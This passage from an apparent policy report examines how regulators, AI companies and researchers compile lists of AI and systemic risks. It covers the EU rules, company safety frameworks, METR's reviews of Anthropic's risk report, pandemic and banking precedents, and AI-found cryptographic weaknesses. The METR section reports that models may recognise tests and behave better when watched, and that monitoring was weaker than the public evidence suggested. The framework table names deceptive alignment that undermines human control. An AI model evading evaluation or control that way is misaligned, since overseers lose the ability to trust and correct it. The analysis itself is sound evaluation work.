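The Digital Services Act offers some evidence on that second kind of duty. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify "any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact. Their assessments must include four categories:

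- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being.

The words "any" and "include" make the four categories a minimum. Hacker and colleagues judge that this law identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does, partly because the older law's categories don't depend on how advanced the technology is. They cover discrimination by a simple ranking program as fully as discrimination by a new one.

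The platforms published their first assessments in late 2024 and largely organised them around the law's categories. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe published an analysis criticising the platforms for concentrating on what users post and paying too little attention to their own design choices, such as the systems that recommend content. They also complained that the reports contained too little data for outsiders to check the conclusions, and little sign that the platforms had consulted the people affected.

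These critics come from organisations that campaign for stricter rules, but anyone can check their main complaint against the published reports. The complaint is also awkward for supporters of either approach, because Article 34 explicitly requires platforms to consider recommendation systems and the platforms still gave them thin treatment. The open duty evidently didn't make them search widely either.

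Past enforcement suggests that regulators can easily prove a company failed to produce a required risk assessment. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first producing one. The app gave users points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and agreed that August to withdraw them permanently from the EU.

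Where a document exists, the Commission must show that it is inadequate, which takes far longer. It opened a wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the company had not properly assessed the addictive effects of features such as endless scrolling. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of more specific duties, involving a misleading verification badge, an incomplete advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

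### How companies change their own lists

AI companies began listing severe risks before the law required it. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. Companies also revise their lists much faster than legislatures revise theirs.

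| Company and date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Demoted autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" | Reaching it should lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment | A system might deliberately undermine human control |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Dropped autonomy as a separate domain | None in the announcement |
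| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion | Usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse cover it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Demoted nuclear and radiological risk to a "research category" | It did not yet meet the criteria for full tracking |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Split autonomy; kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and demoted the rest | Self-improvement creates new challenges for human control |
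| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Misuse could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Both companies were well informed and had looked at much the same research, so the choice of categories evidently depends on more than the evidence. In July 2025, between the two decisions, the EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation and nuclear risk for its most capable models in Europe, although its own framework no longer tracks either. A public list can therefore prevent companies from quietly dropping a category, even if it doesn't help them find a new one.

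OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses risk categories. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. In the April 2025 version, it relies on a broader risk assessment, with advice from outside experts, and tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

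Each criterion is sensible on its own, but together they exclude much of what counts as systemic risk elsewhere. The slow loss of skills in public offices is neither immediate nor easy to measure. The risk from the electricity bots is also excluded, because no test of a single model's capabilities would reveal it. Requiring a risk to be measurable is particularly likely to exclude new kinds of harm, since researchers usually build a test only after somebody has taken the risk seriously.

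Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing fixed commitments with argument. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, it has published regular risk reports that describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company changed two thresholds between its previous risk report and the one of August 2026, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

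Critics also object to a second document, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the complaint that it is weaker than the main policy and doesn't bind the company when it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents, arguing that the company needs flexibility.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models supports Amodei. By his account, which thezvi quotes, the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. It delayed a valuable product over the risk of misuse by outside hackers, which is not among the three threats analysed in its August report. But the report's three headings would not have obliged it to wait, and a company with less money or more competitors might have decided differently.

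### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Naming a risk does not guarantee that a company would notice it. Anthropic's August report tested this for a risk on the company's list. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of the report.

The first threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in settings where it could do great damage. Anthropic divides its argument about this threat into eight claims. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so a reviewer can dispute whether Anthropic has considered enough routes to disaster. None of the government forms described earlier asks officials to defend the list they work from. Anthropic's stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

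*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's verdict. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

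The doubt about detection matters more than the verdict. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high. Suppose also that an assessment reports "low" in 95% of cases when the risk really is low, and in 70% of cases when it is high. After a "low" result, the chance of a high risk is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

If the assessment missed only 10% of high risks, the same result would lower the chance to about 1.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reassuring result from a method that misses many high risks should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

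The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but that right still gives a company some influence over what reviewers write.

METR had raised similar problems earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

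METR then reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with much greater access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

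### Named risks or an open duty

METR's November finding is a good argument for naming risks. Because Anthropic had written down a threshold, the reviewers could challenge it on a specific point, and readers could see what the disagreement was about. An unlisted harm would have had no threshold and probably no data to review. Naming a risk also lets companies share tests and lets a regulator compare their results.

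Supporters of an open duty can argue that narrower approaches let developers overlook unlisted risks. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a new kind of catastrophe has no duty to include it in its framework. OpenAI's criteria favour risks that researchers already know how to measure. Named lists are also a target for lobbying, because removing one heading from a draft is easier than weakening a general duty.

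A company can meet the general duty with very little work. A provider could write that it held a workshop, considered risks to society as a whole and found none specific to its model. That might be true, and the AI Office would struggle to prove otherwise. The office also can't simply order the company to use a better method, because the methods are immature. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release, in a list of research priorities that more than 100 contributors agreed on in Singapore. They put this screening under mental health and consumer protection, although it would be at least as useful for weapons or power grids.

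The EU's combination of four compulsory risks and an open search is probably the best of these designs, since neither part replaces the other. Its weak point is that a provider can drop a risk before anyone outside the company has considered it. The platform cases suggest that requiring a written record of rejected risks would help, because the Commission acted quickly against TikTok when a required document was missing. The Code already requires providers to describe how they searched and to justify the risks they identified, but it doesn't expressly require them to list the ones they rejected. If it did, the provider in the casework example would have to record that it had considered the loss of skills in public offices and explain why it had dismissed that risk. The AI Office could then ask for better reasons, particularly if another provider had kept the same risk on its list.

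## How have fixed lists fared when something new happened?

One way to test a fixed list is to compare it with later events. Four cases are documented well enough to do this: the European Commission's study for the AI Act, Britain's risk register before COVID-19, the international score for large banks, and the lists that AI companies were using when their models found weaknesses in cryptography. These cases can show how lists fail but not how often, because people remember and investigate surprises more than risks that officials spotted in time.

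Hindsight also distorts judgments about whether a list would have identified a risk. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, and mostly didn't notice that this knowledge had influenced them. A fairer test is whether anyone had written down the risk beforehand.

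### The AI Act's own impact assessment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and published its *Impact Assessment* (2021) the same day. The assessment describes the Commission's thorough preparation, which involved an expert group of 52 members, a trial of an ethics checklist with more than 350 organisations, and comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders on an earlier policy paper.

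The Commission identified six problems: risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, authorities without the powers to enforce the rules, legal uncertainty, public mistrust, and national laws that could split the EU market. It traced them to five characteristics of AI systems, including opacity and unpredictability. It then compared the policy options by their effects on the economy, public budgets, society, safety, fundamental rights and the environment.

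The European Commission used the phrase "emerging general-purpose technology" for AI as a whole, much as economists describe electricity, and not for single models that other companies build into their products. The options for binding rules all concerned "AI applications", including the strictest, which would have covered every application regardless of risk. According to a footnote, most AI systems at the time still followed rules written by programmers.

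The cost estimates used the same unit, the individual application. The draft that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed estimated that meeting the main requirements would initially cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 per application. Counting by application works for a company that sells one program for sorting job applicants, but it doesn't settle who should pay, or who should look for faults, when a thousand such programs rely on one model whose supplier had no particular use in mind.

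The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), it wanted firmer reasons for the four banned practices and for the list of high-risk systems. It also asked how to reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing, and how a changing list could give businesses legal certainty. These questions concerned which uses to put on the list. When the Board approved the revised draft in 2021, its remaining objection was about the sources of the cost figures. It did not raise general-purpose models in either opinion.

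Such models entered the law through amendments. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, drafted an article that largely exempted general-purpose systems. The following spring France, the next chair, proposed imposing requirements on them instead. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its officials had evidently started work on this before the public took an interest. Parliament added its own rules for "foundation models" in June 2023, and that December negotiators agreed on the present system, with extra requirements for models that pose systemic risk.

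The general-purpose model mostly introduced a new pathway to harm. A model that absorbs prejudice from its training data and passes it to hundreds of hiring programs harms a right that the Commission had listed, but the Commission had not listed the route from one supplier through many products. The unit of assessment was a bigger problem here than the headings. The proposal let the Commission add high-risk uses later, but only in areas already on the list, and a model without a set use belonged to none of them.

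In the Commission's defence, few products on the European market relied on such models in early 2021, and the draft rules would still have applied to any that were put to a high-risk use. The Commission also warned that AI systems might change in unforeseen ways, and Parliament and the Council were supposed to improve the proposal before it became law.

Still, the gap was visible at the time. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model that could write essays, translate and produce computer code, ten months before the proposal. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published a widely discussed paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. That August a large group of researchers at Stanford University warned that products built on one model would inherit its defects. An official who had followed this debate could have written a paragraph on the subject. Instead, the most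 important addition to the Act came at the amendment stage, when the EU institutions rarely search for risks in a structured way.

### Britain's plans for a pandemic

British officials had a risk category for diseases like COVID-19, but they expected any such outbreak to be small. The government kept a confidential national risk assessment and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The 2017 edition had separate entries for two kinds of outbreak in people.

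| Heading | Scale the government planned for |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Up to half the population ill; 20,000 to 750,000 deaths |
| Emerging infectious diseases | Several thousand people ill; up to 100 deaths |

COVID-19 belonged in the second row by its cause and in the first by its size, with more than 200,000 deaths in the UK.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials worked from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a single account of how bad each risk could plausibly get. For a new disease, they imagined something like SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2003 before health services stopped it. SARS patients usually became infectious only once they were visibly ill, but people with COVID-19 often passed it on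 before they had symptoms. The planners had paid too little attention to that possibility.

The plans contained the same mistake. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it was mainly about coping with the sick and the dead. The country therefore had no system ready for large-scale testing and tracing, and ministers had not worked out what a lockdown would do to schools, businesses or people living alone. The Inquiry found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy once the pandemic arrived.

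In 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. They discussed quarantine, protective equipment and contact tracing, much the same things the country lacked when Covid-19 arrived four years later. People inside the government had identified the danger, but their work hardly changed the main pandemic plan.

In the planners' defence, influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The Inquiry accepted that it was understandable to prioritise influenza, but not to the effective exclusion of other diseases. Some of the planners' work also proved useful, since a draft law for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The Global Health Security Index, an outside scoring tool published in October 2019, had ranked the UK second among 195 countries.

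COVID-19 was a new virus, but the list already included pandemics, so its headings were not the main problem. Officials rated the risk far too low, and their response plan covered only one cause. The list's wording probably contributed, because the drafters attached "pandemic" to influenza, which made it natural to imagine every other new disease as a local outbreak. In the 2023 register, the government replaced "pandemic influenza" with "pandemic", which leaves the cause open.

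### The Basel score for large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, created a score to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The score combined 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
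| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad, 10%; liabilities abroad, 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, 6.67%; liabilities within it, 6.67%; securities issued, 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody, 6.67%; payments, 6.67%; underwriting of shares and bonds, 3.33%; trading volume, 3.33% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, 6.67%; hard-to-value assets, 6.67%; certain securities held for trading or sale, 6.67% |

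For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. They then combine the shares:

Score = 10,000 × Σ (weight × the bank's share of the total)

A bank with 1% of everything measured would score 100. The Committee caps the substitutability category, which affects a few banks that dominate payments or custody. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rising with the score.

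Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. If the worldwide sample's exposures came to roughly $100 trillion, the bank's share was about 0.2%, or 21 points. Its true score would have been lower, because it did little business in derivatives or custody. Yet depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next. The US authorities invoked a legal exception for systemic risk to protect all deposits at the bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. First Republic failed in May.

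Most of the money deposited at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insurance limit, and rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. The Basel indicators measure neither weakness. Their defenders can fairly answer that the Committee designed the score to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely failure is, and that national supervisors are responsible for banks that matter mainly at home. On that view, 21 points was about right, since the failure of Silicon Valley Bank alone didn't bring down the world's banks.

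Hundreds of other American banks had lost money on similar bonds, and their customers could read about it in the news. Ten banks the size of this one, with the same weakness, would score up to 210 points if they were assessed as a single bank, well above the threshold, but none comes close when scored separately. The electricity-trading bots raised the same problem. A bank run is among the oldest harms in finance, but the pathway was partly new because customers now saw the rumours and moved their money on the same phone.

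Credit Suisse partly supports the score, because supervisors had identified the right bank but the measures that came with listing it proved inadequate. The bank was on the Committee's list, held the extra capital and still met its capital requirements when customers lost confidence in it in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with large public guarantees.

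Banks can also use a published formula to work out how to lower their scores. Suppose a bank has a score of 234, which requires extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and holds 4% of the derivatives in the sample. Those derivatives contribute about 27 points. If the bank cuts them by a fifth before the year-end reporting date, its score falls to about 229 and the requirement drops to 1%. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it then needs €2.5 billion less capital, and it can rebuild its derivatives holdings in January.

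In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), Markus Behn and colleagues showed that large banks reduce several of the measured activities at the end of the year, and that banks with more to gain do so more. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende (2020) found that the largest US banks lower their surcharges mainly by shrinking their derivatives in the fourth quarter. The Committee wanted banks to shrink permanently, but a bank that is smaller only on 31 December poses nearly the same risk for the rest of the year. In March 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the whole year, which would make it much harder for banks to lower their surcharges this way.

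### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not programming errors that a patch could correct. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods.

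Neither the companies nor officials have named the algorithms. *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that cryptographers suspect elliptic curves, whose mathematics lets two computers agree on a secret key while strangers listen in. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will show a full-page warning on websites whose security certificates depend on one widely used curve.

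Governments had already listed broken encryption as a harm, but with quantum computers as the cause. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The order responds to the danger that quantum computers may eventually break today's encryption (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for certain uses of the most valuable systems. An AI model that finds a flaw in the mathematics behind encryption is therefore a new pathway to a harm that was already listed.

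The companies' "cyber" categories clearly covered a broken encryption method in some parts of the text but not in others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. A broken encryption method easily fits this definition, but the framework's examples and three capability tiers are about hacking. To reach the top tier, a model must either build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

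A model that helps a team of mathematicians find a flaw in a common algorithm over several weeks might do neither, although the flaw could expose more systems than any single software bug. A bug affects the users of one program, while a flaw in a common algorithm means that browsers, phones, bank servers and identity cards all have to change. California's law has a larger gap. If human hackers later exploited a flaw that a model had discovered, the damage would probably fall outside the law's clause on cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight.

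The cyber risk heading was broad enough to cover this case, but its thresholds were written for a different scenario. That may not have mattered in practice, because the companies didn't wait for a model to reach a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. They add that this is normal in cryptography, where people trust a system only after many others have tried to break it. A heading for cyber risk may well have helped these researchers get staff and computing time, but specialists found the weaknesses by trying to break systems.

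They had reason to try, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had shown in July that AI could now find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The post described two earlier results by Anthropic's researchers and a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

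Outsiders also anticipated it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that, unless AI undermined all the hard problems at once, there could be no better time for it to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies almost certainly had undisclosed discoveries of this kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued its public warning a week later.

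The defenders say they were ready for something like this. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He says in CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that even if it was unexpected, it was broadly among the scenarios his agency had considered. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Whitehouse had already raised a related problem in October 2025. Asked for the most under-appreciated cyber threat from AI, he chose models that reveal more weaknesses than defenders can handle, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*.

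This defence is largely convincing about the remedy. Governments chose the new cryptography to protect against quantum computers, but it also protects against these weaknesses because it relies on different mathematics. Unlike the British pandemic plan, this response worked for a cause it was not prepared for.

It is less convincing about the timing. Officials who expect the danger to come from a machine nobody has built yet can set a deadline years away, but anyone clever enough to find a mathematical flaw can exploit it at once. The British timetable still runs to 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for the rest, and the NCSC stands by it. But Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. OpenAI and Anthropic moved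 their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The replacement is also open to doubt. On 30 November Anthropic published separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. The findings pose no practical threat, but they lowered the company's long-term confidence in one type of lattice. thezvi quotes a group of more than 20 cryptographers who advise combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which a broken method can be replaced quickly. Like Collingridge's corrigible choices, this helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

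Whether to continue the search for cryptographic weaknesses may now be in dispute. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

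### Lists that did their job

A fixed category worked as intended a few months earlier. Cybersecurity is one of three areas that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026 its staff tested Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that they could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI made this public within a day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had listed the category long before Astra existed, and staff ran the tests that revealed the change because of it.

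OpenAI treated its own uncertainty as a reason for concern, whereas Canada's rule for unknown answers does the opposite. But Astra is a fairly easy success, because its capabilities were a new instance of a risk that the whole industry was watching. The company was also assessing its own work.

In the 1990s doctors learned that terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, especially when taken with certain other medicines. In 2005 regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan adopted common guidelines for testing new drugs for an early electrical sign of that disturbance. The same tests apply whatever the molecule, so they can reveal this danger in compounds first made after the guidelines were written.

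Because the sign is imperfect, companies have probably abandoned some drugs that would have been safe. The protection is also narrow. Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks without disturbing the heart's rhythm in this way, so a test for rhythm would not have revealed the risk.

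## How complete are the existing lists of AI risks?

To measure how much a typical list of AI risks leaves out, researchers need something to compare it with. Some have compared published lists with one another, and others have used material by people who weren't working from a list. Statisticians also have ways to estimate how many risks nobody has found yet.

### One list made from 74 documents

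The largest comparison is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, and their searches returned 17,288 records. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when relevant records no longer appeared, which left 9,343 unread.

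When the researchers were ready to stop, the software still had one of four key papers they already knew about several thousand places down the queue. Because they knew the paper existed, they could correct the miss by switching to a second model, which ranked it among the first two.

The search produced 43 suitable documents, and later suggestions from experts added 31. The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where possible. To sort them, the team started with a list of six areas of risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had published in 2022. When risks didn't fit, the team changed the headings and tried again until every relevant risk had a place. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and competition between developers. The final list has seven domains, such as "misinformation"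 and "malicious actors and misuse", divided into 24 subdomains.

On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only two documents cover AI welfare, or whether AI systems could suffer. Only 7% cover multi-agent risks, which include the electricity-trading bots, so an energy company that picked one of these lists at random would very likely have no heading for the bots.

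Combining a few lists can still miss subdomains that few documents cover. Eight random documents have about a 56% chance of all omitting multi-agent risks (0.93⁸) and about a 78% chance of all omitting AI welfare. If every subdomain had the same one-in-three chance of appearing in a document, the eight would together omit only about one of the 24 (24 × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.9).

Lawmakers neglect much the same topics. According to figures on the MIT AI Risk Repository website, AI welfare and multi-agent risks are again among the least covered subdomains in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, along with the concentration of power and environmental harm.

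These percentages compare each document with the combined list, and nobody knows how complete that list is. A risk missing from all 74 documents doesn't lower any document's score. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered only one sector or one category of risk, so a danger known only to hospital engineers, for example, may not be in the database.

The combined list looks fairly stable. The 2024 version had 23 subdomains, and the average source covered 34% of them, according to MIT CSAIL. The fourth version added nine documents and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Yet the researchers have needed only one more subdomain since 2024.

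This is some evidence that the main headings are nearly complete, at least for the risks experts write about. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because experts read and cite one another, and because a new harm can fit under a broad heading that doesn't help anyone find it. The housing department's lost ability to judge need would probably go under "loss of human agency and autonomy", but an officer reading that heading might think only of applicants. Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, but they haven't yet tested whether outsiders can reliably place a new risk in them.

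### A list of systemic risks

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched only for large-scale risks, using the definition in the EU's AI Act. They narrowed 1,781 academic documents to 86, from which they identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks. The categories include discrimination, the economy, warfare, the concentration of power and irreversible social change.

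The sources are probably more useful to an assessor than the categories. "Algorithmic monoculture" and "dependency on providers" both describe the forty cities that buy one housing system, and "trading capabilities" would point an energy regulator to the bots. Pairing each source with each category gives 650 combinations, and a team could also pair the categories with the sources in the EU's Code of Practice. One source is the difficulty of noticing and measuring harm from AI, since much of it is subtle or slow.

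Uuk and colleagues call their list a first version based on a rapid review, and they didn't judge whether any of the risks was plausible. Their search was also limited to phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". It would have missed a study of caseworkers losing their skills, however widespread the loss, unless the study used one of these phrases.

The two lists also cannot serve as independent checks on each other, because Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery co-wrote both, and each team drew on published work about AI risk.

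### What companies tell their shareholders

A more independent test is to check whether the list fits statements that people made for another purpose. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to sort what British listed companies had written about AI in 9,821 annual reports, most of them from 2020 to 2025. For risks, the model chose from ten fixed categories, such as cybersecurity, workforce impacts and national security.

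To test whether the ten fixed categories were enough, Jaworski and Sutton had the model create its own labels for 100 passages about AI risks, without showing it the categories. The model classified 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, such as one for AI fraud exposure and another for generative AI fraud risk. The researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes, six of which matched fixed categories. The other two, data governance and model ethics, had no exact counterpart but were close to the categories for regulation and reputation. No remaining group of labels suggested a missing category.

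However, four of the ten fixed categories didn't emerge as themes either: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security. The absence of the last two could easily be chance, because companies rarely mention them. A theme that occurs in 1% of passages has a 38% chance of being absent from 96 passages (0.99⁹⁶). The chance of missing a rare theme may well be higher, since the passages came from a set of only 30 reports by 15 companies, and companies tend to repeat themselves.

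The absence of technical failures from the themes is unlikely to be due to chance. When the model used the fixed categories, it found such failures in 24% of all reports published in 2025, which is nearly 60% of those that mentioned any AI risk. The researchers probably merged some labels for unreliable models into themes such as model ethics. If merging can hide a category this common, it can also hide a type of risk that nobody has identified yet.

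Annual reports are also a narrow source, because companies write them for investors and regulators and have little reason to describe harm to other people. Jaworski and Sutton found only four reports in the whole collection that described an incident AI had already caused. Their test is decent evidence that the ten categories cover most of what large companies say about AI risk, but it can't show that the categories cover most of the harm from AI.

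### What people complain about on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, studied problems described by people who use AI or live with its effects. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and grouped them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without access to any existing list.

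Two of the researchers compared the result with the 24 MIT subdomains.

| Coverage by the Reddit list | MIT subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Privacy; fraud and scams; overreliance on AI |
| Partial | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons (only cyberattacks appear); multi-agent risks |
| None | 3 | Concentration of power; environmental harm; AI welfare |

Rowe and colleagues also found harms on Reddit that are not on the MIT list, including unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, extra work for staff whose managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

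Whether the first three are missing depends on how finely one divides the headings. In their own comparison, Rowe and colleagues match the drivers' complaints to the MIT subdomains on unequal performance and inequality, and the training data to the subdomain on the devaluation of human effort. They also count the category with most of the complaints about early adoption as a partial match for "competitive dynamics", which leaves only the grief without a match in the table.

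About 8,500 posts describe users' grief at losing an AI model. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Some users wrote as if they were mourning a friend. The MIT list covers emotional dependence on AI, so an assessor could have identified this harm under that heading. But the heading draws attention to what happens while people use a product, and this grief comes from its removal. A company assessing GPT-5 would naturally consider how the new model might affect its users, and could overlook the harm of withdrawing the old one.

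The Reddit study can also miss risks, because Reddit users are more often young, male, American and highly educated than the general population, and more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the writer. People can write about a chatbot that changed its tone overnight, but they are unlikely to notice that power is slowly shifting towards a few companies, or to connect a higher electricity price with trading bots. The filter also let through many irrelevant posts. Of the 50 selected posts that the researchers checked, only 35 were about harm from AI.

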